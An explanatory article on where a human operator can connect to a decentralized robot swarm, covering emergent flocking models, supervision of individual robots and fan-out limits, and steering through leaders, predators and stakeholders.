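# Where a human supervisor should attach in a decentralized robot swarm

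## What a robot swarm is and where a person can connect to it

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by following local rules and interacting with their neighbors, without the group's behavior being programmed into any one of them. Engineers have proposed swarms for reconnaissance, environmental monitoring, search and rescue, and combat. Most designs are decentralized, meaning no single robot or computer plans for all the others. As a result, losing one robot does little harm, and the same rules work for ten robots or a thousand.

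The same design leaves a supervisor with no obvious place to connect. On most machines, the controls connect to the part that makes the decisions. In a decentralized swarm, all the robots make decisions at once, and none of them has a complete picture of the swarm. Still, few designers want to leave people out. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, gives three reasons for keeping an operator: a person can notice and correct failures of the automation, may know things the robots cannot sense, and can tell them when the goal of the mission has changed. Designers therefore need to choose an attachment point, the place in the system where the supervisor receives information and sends commands.

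### What counts as a swarm

A fleet of remotely piloted aircraft is not a swarm, whatever its size, because each aircraft is controlled by its own crew. Such fleets also need many people. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites an estimate that keeping one Predator, an American military drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. One expert interviewed for the study called swarms the opposite of the Predator, since a single person would run many robots.

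Drone light shows look much more like swarms, but most are not. In February 2026 a Chinese company flew a record 22,580 drones from a single computer in Hefei, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). If each drone in a show follows a flight path written in advance, the drones don't need to react to one another. Intel's show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, with 1,218 drones, worked this way: an external computer commanded each drone, and the drones made no decisions. People still call such displays swarms. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* credits a May 2026 flight of 33,615 drones in Sichuan with "distributed control" in "a single swarm", which may or may not mean that the drones coordinated among themselves. As Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out, an observer who does not know the algorithms has trouble telling such a display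 from a swarm.

Researchers do not agree on what "swarm" means either. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use a loose working definition, robots that coordinate their actions toward a common goal, and found experts who would accept two robots as a swarm and others who wanted at least 40. Kolling and colleagues define it more narrowly. Robots in an ordinary multi-robot team have explicit goals, plans and roles, much like players on a basketball team. In a swarm, no one states the global behavior; it emerges from local interactions, and a single robot could probably do little of use alone. Swarms in this narrower sense are hard to supervise because they have no central computer for an operator to connect to, as a light show does.

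### How local rules make a flock or a ring

Emergent behavior is a pattern of the whole group, such as flocking, that results from the robots' local interactions. The best-known demonstration comes from biology. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, simulated animals that move at a constant speed and react only to neighbors within three nested zones. Ten times per simulated second, each individual picks a new heading:

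- If any neighbor is in the innermost zone, the zone of repulsion, the individual turns away and disregards everyone else.
- Otherwise it lines up with neighbors in the middle zone, the zone of orientation, and heads toward neighbors in the outer zone, the zone of attraction. With neighbors in both, it takes the average of the two directions.
- A small random error shifts the result, and a limit on turning speed may keep the individual from reaching its new heading at once.

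None of these rules specifies the shape of the group. Couzin and colleagues used two numbers to describe the shapes that appeared. The first, polarization, is the length of the average heading, p = |(1/N) Σ vᵢ|, where N is the number of individuals and vᵢ is an arrow of length one along the heading of individual i. It is close to 1 when everyone points the same way and close to 0 when the headings cancel out. The second, angular momentum, is high when the individuals circle the group's center in the same direction.

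Changing only the widths of the orientation and attraction zones produced four patterns in a group of 100 individuals. With almost no orientation zone, the group is a disordered cluster, like a cloud of midges. A narrow orientation zone with a wide attraction zone gives a ring, or torus, that rotates around an empty core and has low polarization and high angular momentum. Widening the orientation zone gives a parallel group that resembles a flock of birds, and widening it further gives a rigid formation in which individuals rarely change places.

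More strangely, Couzin and colleagues found that a group's pattern can depend on its history. They slowly widened the orientation zone while a simulation ran. The cluster turned into a ring when the zone's radius approached 1.5 times that of the repulsion zone, and the ring turned into a flock beyond 2.5. When they narrowed the zone again, the flock stayed a flock until the radius fell below 1.5, then dissolved into a cluster without forming a ring. Between those two values, identical individuals under identical rules could form either a ring or a flock, although no individual had any record of what the group had done before. An operator who knew the whole program would still have to look at the swarm to know which pattern it was in.

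### Attractors, and a doubt about them

An attractor is a stable group pattern to which the swarm returns after a small disturbance. It is usually pictured as a ball in a valley, which rolls back after a light push but goes over the ridge into the next valley if pushed hard enough. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues applied the idea to robots in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*. Their simulated robots move in a plane, steer by the sum of repulsion, orientation and attraction terms, and detect distant neighbors only some of the time. They argue that the flock and the ring are both attractors under the same setting.

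If so, the operator can treat the swarm as a device with two states, a ring for watching a perimeter and a flock for moving somewhere. That is much less work than tracking the positions and headings of 100 robots, and the operator can look away between commands. The valleys also show up when a command fails. In one set of simulations, Brown and colleagues pulled some of the robots in a ring toward a distant point until the whole group flew off as a flock. When the pull stopped, the stretched-out flock usually curled back into a ring. Turning the robots' headings instead of pulling on their positions produced a flock that lasted.

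The argument that the flock is an attractor treats the orientation term by itself and relies on simulations for the rest, so an operator cannot take it as a proof for the full model. In *Spatial Models of Bistability in Biological Collectives*, Paley, Leonard and colleagues analyzed the stability of a related model mathematically. They found that circular and parallel motion can both occur when the radius within which individuals align is smaller than the radius of the circle they travel.

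But the original fish model seems to have only one valley at any setting. Chan and Kanso (2026), in *Noise-induced collective memory in schooling fish*, reran it many times with 100 fish. The fish formed a ring when the alignment zone was 2 body lengths and a parallel school when it was 4. The switch came at about 3.1, where the fish kept circling to the end in some runs and broke into a school partway through in others. Chan and Kanso conclude that the ring loses stability and the school gains it at that point, and that random error near it produces the apparent memory. On their account, the valley floor is so flat near the switch that the ball takes a long time to roll to the bottom.

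Brown and colleagues' robots follow different equations, so this does not refute their work, but it does mean that someone has to check whether each rule set has two stable patterns. If the patterns are true attractors, an operator can leave a ring of robots and return to find a ring. In the fish model, a ring near the switching point can break up and head off in a straight line without any command.

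### How the robots coordinate is a separate matter

The defense analyst Paul Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, sorted swarms into four kinds of organization, which writers on military swarms often borrow:

- Central: the robots send information to one planner, which gives each robot its task.
- Hierarchical: squad-level controllers direct small groups of robots and take direction from controllers above them.
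- Consensus: the robots communicate with one another and settle on a solution by voting or by bidding for tasks.
- Emergent: each robot reacts to what its neighbors do, or to changes they make in the environment, as animals in a flock or termites in a nest do.

Swarms further down the list need less communication and depend less on any one robot, but their actions are harder to predict. Central and hierarchical planning can reach a good enough answer faster, but they need the bandwidth to carry data to the planner and instructions back. Scharre counts all four kinds as swarms. The tighter definition excludes centrally planned groups. Supervision is hardest for the consensus and emergent kinds.

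The list describes how the robots coordinate with one another, but leaves open where a person connects to them. In an emergent swarm, for example, a person can broadcast a command to every robot, take over three of them, or only watch. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate these questions by asking what orders people give, how the system distributes the resulting tasks, and how the robots carry them out together. Scharre also discusses the forms of human control in a separate passage.

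Controlling a swarm involves several jobs. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes operators who define goals for a swarm, monitor its performance and overrule its decisions. The three jobs don't have to use the same connection to the swarm. Kolling and colleagues describe a network of 112 robots in which one "gateway" robot passed new software into the swarm and supplied data about the swarm's state to the operator's screen. They also describe one-way links that let an operator broadcast to every robot but receive nothing back. One could build a swarm that reports through a gateway, takes its direction from a few selected robots, and carries a separate radio receiver in each robot for an order to land. Different people can also do the different jobs. Scharre imagines one controller who watches the health of the vehicles, another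 who sets goals, and a third who approves the use of force.

### Four places to attach

In this example, one operator supervises 100 robots searching for missing people. Each robot can work alone for 300 seconds before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and it then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. The two times are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, but the group size is realistic. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) asked that question about robots doing real-world tasks, and Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports that one person can. However, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that a universal limit is impractical because the limit varies so much with the task,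 the interface and the swarm's behavior.

The operator could supervise each robot individually. Every robot reports its own state, and the operator attends to them one at a time, perhaps redirecting one and then checking what another has found. This gives the finest control and the clearest view of a broken robot, but the work grows with the number of robots. The number one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance is called the fan-out, and a swarm larger than that would need more operators, which military planners would like to avoid. "I don't want 100-250 Soldiers or Marines running around with joysticks," said Chung, who managed a Pentagon research program on swarms, in the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*.

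Or the operator could steer the swarm through a few selected robots. Five of the 100 respond to the operator, and the others respond to those five as they would to any neighbor, so the influence spreads from robot to robot. What the operator can achieve then depends on how many robots they influence (span) and how long or how strongly they keep up that influence (persistence).

An operator who commands the group as a whole gives a different kind of instruction, such as "spread out," "search this valley" or "come back." The operator does not need to know which robot goes where, and the same command can work for 100 robots as well as for ten. But the operator does need to understand how the group will respond.

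Under a veto, the swarm acts on its own, but the operator can stop or forbid an action. Navies have long run ships on a similar principle, command by negation, in which subordinates announce what they intend to do and go ahead unless a superior objects. The operator of the search robots would see that 30 of them are about to leave the valley for the next ridge, and would intervene only if that looked like a mistake.

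Kolling and colleagues divide the ways of controlling a swarm differently, into four channels. An operator can switch the robots between algorithms, such as "disperse" and "gather"; set parameters, such as the width of an orientation zone; change the environment, usually by placing virtual beacons or scent trails that nearby robots detect; or use leaders. Using leaders is a form of steering through selected robots, while choosing algorithms and setting parameters are ways of commanding the group. Changing the environment is mostly a way of commanding the group too, because the command specifies a place and not particular robots. But a beacon reaches only the robots that come near it, so it can work like a local nudge.

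Two of the four placements have no channel of their own. Supervising each robot has none because the channels are meant for swarms, where the aim is to avoid managing robots one by one. The veto has none because the channels describe steering. Any of the channels could still carry a stop order. For example, a supervisor could veto what the swarm is doing by switching every robot to an algorithm called "land".

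### In the loop and on the loop

*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) defines two common terms for human oversight. A person is in the loop if the system cannot proceed without that person's decision, and on the loop if the system can proceed alone while the person supervises and can change what it does. For example, suppose a search robot detects body heat and prepares to drop a medical kit. The operator is in the loop if the robot must wait for confirmation, and on the loop if the robot drops the kit unless the operator cancels.

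Being on the loop can mean watching in real time (synchronous supervision), reviewing the system's work now and then to correct what it does next (asynchronous), or setting limits before it starts (anticipatory). The U.S. Air Force encountered the anticipatory kind when it tested Perdix, a group of 103 small drones released from an aircraft. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but the drones worked out their paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to ask for a box of airspace instead.

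Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, of the German Aerospace Center, use these terms to argue against decentralized swarms for missions where failure costs lives. They write that people have trouble understanding and influencing emergent behavior as it happens, so such swarms are poorly suited to real-time supervision and keeping a person in the loop becomes "virtually impossible". They would put a central command node in charge and have the operator connect to that. They therefore treat the missing attachment point as a reason not to build the decentralized swarm at all. Their evidence is weaker than their wording suggests, because they tested no operators and based the comparison on qualitative ratings drawn from other studies. The central design's scores for fault tolerance and communication also depend on adding backup command nodes and a mesh network.

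Periodic review and limits set in advance remain possible in a decentralized swarm. With the 100 search robots, the operator can set the boundary of the search before launch, then review the ground covered every half hour and redraw the boundary. The operator can order all the robots to land without knowing why the swarm is behaving as it is, but needs some idea of what it will do next to know when to give that order.

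## Supervising each robot

Suppose one of the 100 search robots stops beside a collapsed house and reports something warm under the roof. An operator who supervises each robot can check its camera, see that the warm object is a stove, and send the robot on while the other 99 keep searching. If the operator is wrong and leaves a person behind, investigators can establish who made the decision and what was on the screen.

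The case for supervising each robot is strong, and commanding the robots as a group loses some of the benefits. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) ran three experiments and found that group commands are necessary at large scale but make it harder for the operator to observe and direct any single agent. Hunt and colleagues point out that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose a fault, even when a heat map reduces what they have to monitor. Kolling and colleagues describe an operator who authenticates each weapon release in turn. This arrangement also best suits the legal argument for judging each attack.

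All of this depends on the operator having time to look at the evidence. An operator who approves a decision after a two-second glance has still made the decision, but has seen very little of the evidence.

### How many robots one person can attend to

Estimates of the limit usually start from what happens when the operator ignores a robot. Its performance generally declines, and its neglect tolerance is the time before performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the example of a robot that drives in a given direction until it hits an obstacle or covers a set distance. The operator can ignore it while it keeps moving. With more trees and rocks in its way, the neglect time gets shorter, although the robot is the same.

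Each robot then goes through a cycle. It works alone for the neglect time, NT, and takes up the operator's attention for the interaction time, IT. It therefore uses a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time. For a search robot that is 20 / 320, or one sixteenth. The fan-out is the number of such fractions that fit into one person's attention:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

With the numbers for the search robots, 1 + 300/20 = 16. Six operators could handle only 96 robots, so 100 robots need seven.

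Sixteen robots at 20 seconds each fill the whole 320-second cycle, so the operator has no slack. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. Staying within 70 percent limits each operator to 11 search robots, so the swarm needs ten operators.

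The formula also holds only if the robots need attention at different times. If ten of them need it at once, the last one waits 180 seconds while the operator deals with the other nine, and it performs below the acceptable level the whole time. Such bunching seems likely in a real search, since a gust of wind or a patch of smoke will affect many robots in the same area at once.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore add a waiting time, WT:

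FO = 1 + NT / (IT + WT)

An average wait of 20 seconds would reduce the fan-out of the search robots from 16 to 8.5. A robot in a queue doesn't use the operator's time, because the operator is busy with another robot, so the extra term is better understood as a penalty for leaving robots unattended. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

Robots also wait when the operator has not noticed a problem. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, each operator supervised four drones that flew a planned attack on air defenses largely by themselves. The operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened and gave the orders to arm and fire. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent. Unnoticed problems were the main source of delay, ahead of the queue. The simulation never had more than four drones, so it gives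 no direct evidence about 16.

Sharing the robots among operators would shorten the queue. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* compares giving each operator a fixed set of robots with a call center, where operators serve whichever robots need help. If ten robots requested help at once, a call center with seven operators would leave three waiting for 20 seconds. However, operators would often get a robot that someone else handled last, and 20 seconds might no longer be enough to work out what it was doing.

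### What happens when robots depend on one another

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how fast its running time grows with the size of the problem. Kolling and colleagues apply the same idea to the operator's effort, and distinguish three classes of cost for n robots:

- Constant, or O(1): the operator draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves. The drawing takes the same effort for ten robots as for 100.
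- Proportional, or O(n): each robot needs its own share of attention, as when every robot searches a separate region. Doubling the number of robots doubles the work, and doubling the number of operators makes up for it.
- Faster than proportional, or O(>n): the robots have to coordinate, but the operator must do the coordinating. An example is steering several robots that are pushing one box.

The fan-out formula is a special case of models in which the supervisor's workload grows in proportion to the number of robots. It works if attending to one robot doesn't affect the others, which is a reasonable assumption for robots in separate regions but a poor one for a swarm.

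Suppose the search robots keep a set distance from their neighbors, and the operator pulls one back to recheck a ditch. The neighbors spread out to fill the gap, and one gets stuck in some trees. The operator now has to rescue that robot too, perhaps long before its 300 seconds are up. Its neglect time therefore depends on what the operator does to the robots nearby. The operator's correction also may not last. In a flock, a robot that the operator turns manually will start lining up with its neighbors again as soon as the operator stops controlling it.

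If half of all corrections make another one necessary, each original fault takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 corrections on average. That is 40 seconds of work instead of the 20 assumed in the formula, so the fan-out drops to about 8.5. If every correction makes another one necessary, the operator never finishes. Adding robots to the same valley packs them closer together and makes these knock-on faults more common, so the work grows faster than the number of robots. If the robots stay far apart, the work stays proportional to their number, but at a higher rate than in the formula.

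*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) presents a version of the problem in a simulated escape room, where a player directs robots that fetch keys and open doors. The robots can plan around most obstructions, but occasionally they block the only available path, and the player has to cancel their tasks and untangle them by hand.

### What operators have managed

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people race to guide simulated robots through a maze until the robots had touched all ten targets. Eight people took part in each competition, which offered cash prizes because earlier volunteers had often made little effort. Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 robots, deliberately more than anyone could use, and measured fan-out as the average number in motion.

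The robots came in three types, all with the same controls. The simple type drove straight toward its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing type could get around small obstacles but not out of a dead end. The planning type worked out a path through the area its sensors covered.

| Type of robot | Mean fan-out, 35% obstacles | Mean fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
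| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Robot speed and screen resolution also affected fan-out. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robot, its fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving constantly. A lower screen resolution, which forced people to scroll around the maze, reduced the planning robot's fan-out from 5.11 to 3.97. None of these robots could crash or break down, so real ones would probably have done worse.

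A robot can move without doing anything useful. Crandall and Cummings (2007) measured results more directly in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze, and any robot still inside after eight minutes was destroyed. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something on video. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then leveled off. But people with six or eight robots also lost more of them and got worse at choosing which robot to help next. The best results came with between four and six robots.

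These numbers don't contradict the estimate of 16 for the search robots, since the simulated robots needed attention much more often than every 300 seconds. A more serious problem is that the formula did not predict the results reliably. Crandall and Cummings used measurements from one team size to predict the best team size overall, and the basic formula's answer rose with the size of the team measured. People with fewer robots tended to micromanage them, changing a robot's goal or route when it appeared to behave erratically, which made the neglect time look short. Adding waiting times gave more consistent predictions, but they were too low. None of the four methods they tried consistently gave an answer between four and six.

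Operators may also have work of their own. In Popović, Schlafly and colleagues' *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, 16 people collected treasure in a virtual city while adversaries chased them and three drones helped them keep watch. In one condition they had to draw a separate path for each drone, and the experimenters say they used only three drones partly because this method scales poorly. Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues write in *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* that players in a fast game between two swarms can no longer think in terms of individual robots as the number of robots grows and the time to plan shrinks. In the field trials where one commander supervised more than 100 vehicles, the orders mostly went to groups.

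The newest of these experiments helps explain why Hunt and colleagues reject a universal limit. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 flocking drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to name its color. Accuracy fell when the flock was eight drones larger than in the previous clip. After a small reduction, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. The load on an operator can therefore depend on how many robots there were a moment ago. The experiment tested only watching, and Hunt and colleagues expect machines to take over most of that job. Still, a swarm that is losing robots may not get easier to supervise as quickly as its shrinking size suggests.

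### Robots that can be left alone for longer

Neglect times may grow as robots improve. By the formula, a search robot that needs 20-second interactions would have to work alone for 1,980 seconds, or 33 minutes, to reach a fan-out of 100. That seems possible, and autonomy clearly helps. Olsen and Wood's planning robot had more than three times the fan-out of the simple one. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a smaller gain for a simulated robot in urban search and rescue, with a fan-out of 2.30 when the robot could plan and 1.66 when it could not.

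But the interaction time rises above 20 seconds as the number of robots grows. Before helping a robot, the operator has to decide which one needs help and then work out what is happening to it. Olsen and Goodrich expect both tasks to take longer with more robots, and they suspect that understanding each new situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. Even if choosing the next robot takes only a fifth of a second for every robot on the screen, a neglect time of 33 minutes gives a fan-out of about 62 instead of 100.

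People also don't leave a robot alone for as long as it could work unaided. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing it with no user present, but the results were consistently too long. Real users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, or gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with anything harder. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new model that separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it as the gap between the two times widens. In that study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed that the new model was more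 accurate in a less predictable setting.

A search robot that could safely work alone for 33 minutes is little help to an operator who checks on it every five. Teaching operators when to trust the robot might raise fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise, more than further improving the robot would.

### Referring only the decisions that matter

Nobody would need to look at every robot regularly if the robots did the routine work and referred only selected decisions to a person, such as whether a warm object is a survivor. If each search robot refers one decision an hour and each decision takes 20 seconds, 100 robots produce 2,000 seconds of work per hour. In theory, one operator could handle that load, since they would be busy 56 percent of the time, well under the 70 percent ceiling.

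It works less well when the operator also has to notice trouble. Cummings and Mitchell studied a highly automated system of this kind, in which the operator steps in only for exceptions, and found that lapses in the operator's awareness still reduced the predicted capacity by 36 percent. They also note that people lose track of a situation when they have too little to do or too much.

Much also depends on how the system chooses what to refer to the operator. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of software that sends the operator to whichever robot has made the least progress. It will keep sending the operator back to a robot with a broken wheel that should be abandoned. They warn that a bad measure of need can be worse than showing the operator each robot in turn. An automatic choice may also lengthen the interaction, because the operator must first work out why the software picked that robot.

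Alerts also change where people look. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), novices had to monitor three or six simulated robots and correct any that strayed from their routes. Another robot strayed every five seconds. In half of the conditions, a list beside the map showed explicit warnings. People were more likely to fixate on the alerts when the system showed them. This is useful if the alerts cover everything important, but otherwise the operator may pay less attention to the part of the map where an unreported problem is developing.

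Referral also restores much of what made individual supervision attractive, because the operator sees the evidence for the referred decisions and can take responsibility for them. But if a robot classifies a person under a gray blanket as rubble and drives on, it doesn't refer the decision, so no one looks at the picture.

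## Steering through leaders and other selected robots

An operator who steers five of the 100 search robots has far less to attend to than one who supervises them all. If each of the five takes a sixteenth of the operator's time, as in the fan-out calculation, together they take 31 percent. The other 95 take none as long as they follow the five.

Animal groups seem to need surprisingly few guides. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated groups in which only some members know where to go. Every individual reacts to its neighbors much as in the 2002 fish model, and an informed one then adds its preferred direction:

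d′ = (d + ωg) / |d + ωg|

Here d is the direction an informed individual would take because of its neighbors, and g is the direction it prefers, both unit vectors. With ω = 0 it ignores its preference. Near ω = 1 it weighs its preference and its neighbors about equally, and above 1 it gives its preference more weight. Uninformed individuals have no preferred direction and cannot tell who is informed.

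Couzin and colleagues found that larger groups need a smaller share of informed individuals to travel with a given accuracy. They also point out that about 5 percent of a honeybee swarm can guide the rest to a new nest. Five percent of the search robots would be five robots.

When five of 50 individuals were informed, raising the strength of their preference, ω, made the group's heading more accurate but also made the group more likely to break up. In a group of 100 where six guides preferred one direction and five preferred another, the group went roughly between the two directions if they were close, and usually took the majority's direction if they were far apart. An operator who tried to divide a swarm of 100 robots by sending three leaders up one valley and two up the next might therefore find all of them in the first valley.

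Some evidence suggests that a human guide also helps. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) describes a small user study in which a person steered one robot in a swarm searching for radiation sources. The robot could push its neighbors away or send them in a chosen direction. Swarms with an operator were significantly better at finding the sources than fully autonomous ones.

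### Leaders, predators, mediators and stakeholders

Researchers have tried several kinds of selected robots:

- A leader goes where the operator directs it, and nearby robots follow.
- A predator also goes where the operator directs it, but nearby robots flee from it.
- A mediator is a robot that the operator moves around inside a group or at its edge to change the group's shape.
- A stakeholder weighs the operator's input against the influence of its neighbors. The informed animals in Couzin and colleagues' model are stakeholders in this sense.

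Leading works better than chasing for moving a group somewhere. Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, simulated a school of fish that a person guided to food. A typical fish was under a leader's influence about 75 percent of the time, but under a predator's less than a third, because fish stay close to a leader they follow and soon get out of range of a predator they flee. Only one person did the steering, so the exact figures mean little, but the explanation does not depend on that person's skill.

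Predators are still useful for breaking up a group or clearing the area around a dangerous spot. In *Leader And Predator Based Swarm Steering For Multiple Tasks*, Goel, Lewis and colleagues study both leaders and predators for swarms that must divide among several tasks and regroup for larger ones.

Leaders can also make up for a poor radio link to the operator. Goodrich and colleagues compared two ways of gathering some of 100 simulated robots at a target. In one, the operator broadcast a virtual point of attraction to the robots around it and had to keep broadcasting to hold them there. In the other, the operator sent orders to up to ten robots acting as leaders, which attracted the robots near them. As the simulation dropped more of the operator's messages, up to 99 percent, performance declined much less with leaders. A leader needed to receive its order only once, while robots that depended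 on the broadcast kept switching between gathering and drifting apart. The simulation assumed perfect contact between robots, which smoke or hills would prevent.

But a leader limits what the group can do. In these models, a robot near a leader stops responding to its ordinary neighbors, except to avoid collisions in the fish model. Goodrich, Kerman and colleagues (2012) found in *What Types of Interactions do Bio-Inspired Robot Swarms and Flocks Afford* that leaders and predators force the group into a single flocking structure. In the 2011 simulations, leaders that headed for a goal tended to leave a rotating ring of robots behind. Stakeholders can guide a group while it keeps its structure, but one or two had very little effect in a group of 50. With five or more, stakeholders brought the group closer to its target than the same number of leaders did.

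Strong ties between robots can make it harder for an operator to spread a swarm out through mediators. Brown, Jung and Goodrich, in *Balancing Human and Inter-Agent Influences for Shared Control of Bio-Inspired Collectives*, placed four mediators in the middle of a simulated ring of 70 robots and moved them outward to the corners of a square. The ring stretched along with them. When each robot responded to its five, six or seven nearest neighbors, the group broke apart partway through, but it held together if the mediators moved more slowly. With more than seven neighbors, the group broke apart at any speed. Strong ties helped when the mediators moved back in. The group took 92 seconds to contract when each robot responded to one neighbor and 34 seconds when it responded to seven. An operator who wants search robots to spread out around a lake may therefore need a more loosely connected swarm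 than one who wants to call them back.

### Whether the other robots should recognize the leader

Nearby robots recognize and copy an explicit leader, but they treat a tacit leader like any other neighbor. Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2013), in *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms*, had people steer a swarm to a series of goal points with each kind of leader. With an explicit leader, every robot matched the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbor that had already done so. With a tacit leader, every robot matched the average of all the neighbors it sensed. People did significantly better with the explicit leader, but the swarm stayed more cohesive and better connected with the tacit one.

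A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a tacit leader turns 90 degrees and a nearby robot averages the headings of nine neighbors, including the leader. The average shifts by only about 7 degrees, so the turn spreads slowly. A robot that recognizes the leader makes the whole turn at once, and the robots behind it follow in a chain.

Sensing error should change the comparison. If each robot misreads a heading by about 5 degrees at random, a chain of four copies gives a typical error of 5 × √4 = 10 degrees. A robot that averages nine readings has a typical error of 5 / √9, or less than 2 degrees. The experiments agree with this only in part:

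- In simulations, Amraii, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms*, found that the tacit method was much slower but tolerated noise slightly better. When people did the steering, error reduced performance equally under both methods.
- *Control of swarms with multiple leader agents* (2014) tested people who steered through several leaders, which changed during the run. Here error did hurt the explicit method more, although it still performed better overall.
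- Walker reports that the tacit method came out ahead when the error was significant. That fits with a better overall result for explicit leaders if they gained more in the accurate runs than they lost in the noisy ones.

Explicit leaders are therefore the better choice if the robots sense one another well. The case for them is much weaker in heavy smoke or with cheap sensors.

The experiment with several leaders also varied the number of leaders. Operators reached the most goals when every robot was within one communication link of a leader. They reached far fewer when some robots were two links away, but increasing the distance to three or four links made no statistically significant difference. Operators with fewer leaders had more trouble with sensing error. An operator who can't keep every robot within one link of a leader may therefore lose little by using only a few leaders, provided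 the sensors are good.

### Why a leader's position matters

As an example, one leader and two followers move along a straight track. At every step, each follower moves to the average position of the robots whose signals it can receive, and the leader goes wherever the operator sends it. The example leaves out collisions.

With the leader at one end, the order is leader, A, B. Robot A hears the leader and B, while B hears only A. All three start at 0 meters, and the operator wants A at 4 meters and B at 2.

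1. The operator moves the leader to 4. A moves to (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, and B moves to where A was, at 0.
2. The operator moves the leader to 8. A moves to (8 + 0) / 2 = 4, and B moves to where A was, at 2.

The operator can also reach any other pair of positions in two steps, but cannot hold the robots there. At the next step, B moves to 4.

With the leader in the middle, A and B each receive information only from the leader. Both move to its position at every step, so the operator can bring them to any point on the track but can never separate them. If they covered only part of the distance at each step, any initial gap between them would shrink at a rate the leader cannot change.

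Control theorists call a group controllable if the leader's motion alone can bring the followers to any combination of positions. Tanner (2004), in *On the controllability of nearest neighbor interconnections*, worked out conditions for this with a single leader and found that adding links can make a group uncontrollable. Suppose B in the first arrangement can hear both the leader and A. A now averages the positions of the leader and B, and B averages those of the leader and A, so the gap between A and B is multiplied by −1/2 at every step. The leader's position cancels out of the gap, so the leader can no longer separate the two followers.

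Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009), in *Controllability of multi-agent systems from a graph-theoretic perspective*, traced such failures to symmetry. If two followers could trade places without changing the network around the leader, the leader cannot control them independently, however it moves. A lack of symmetry helps but does not guarantee control.

Controllability matters when an operator must send different robots to different places, but not when the whole swarm is going to the next valley. Even if a swarm is controllable, meaning that the right sequence of moves exists, a person is unlikely to find that sequence for 100 robots without a computer with data on which robots can hear which. In real swarms, unlike in the example, the network changes as the robots move, and one robot may respond to another that does not respond to it. Brown and colleagues note that this one-way influence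 is important for avoiding the loss of control that symmetric networks can cause.

There is less experimental work on where to put the leader. Tiwari, Jain and colleagues write in *Effect of Leader Placement on Robotic Swarm Control* that researchers have not adequately studied how a leader's position affects its influence. In Couzin and colleagues' model, the informed individuals tended to end up at the front without being instructed to.

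### Turning a flock into a ring

A few robots may be enough to guide a flock, but changing its pattern takes many more. In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich tested how many stakeholders were needed to turn 100 simulated robots from a flock into a ring. Both patterns appear to be attractors in their model, so the robots should keep the new pattern after the operator stops influencing them.

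Each stakeholder has a priority ρ between 0 and 1. An ordinary robot moves toward its neighbors, in a direction a. A stakeholder replaces a with a blend of a and q, the direction of a point that the operator has chosen:

(ρq + (1 − ρ)a) / |ρq + (1 − ρ)a|

It still lines up with its neighbors and avoids collisions. At a priority of 1 its neighbors no longer attract it at all.

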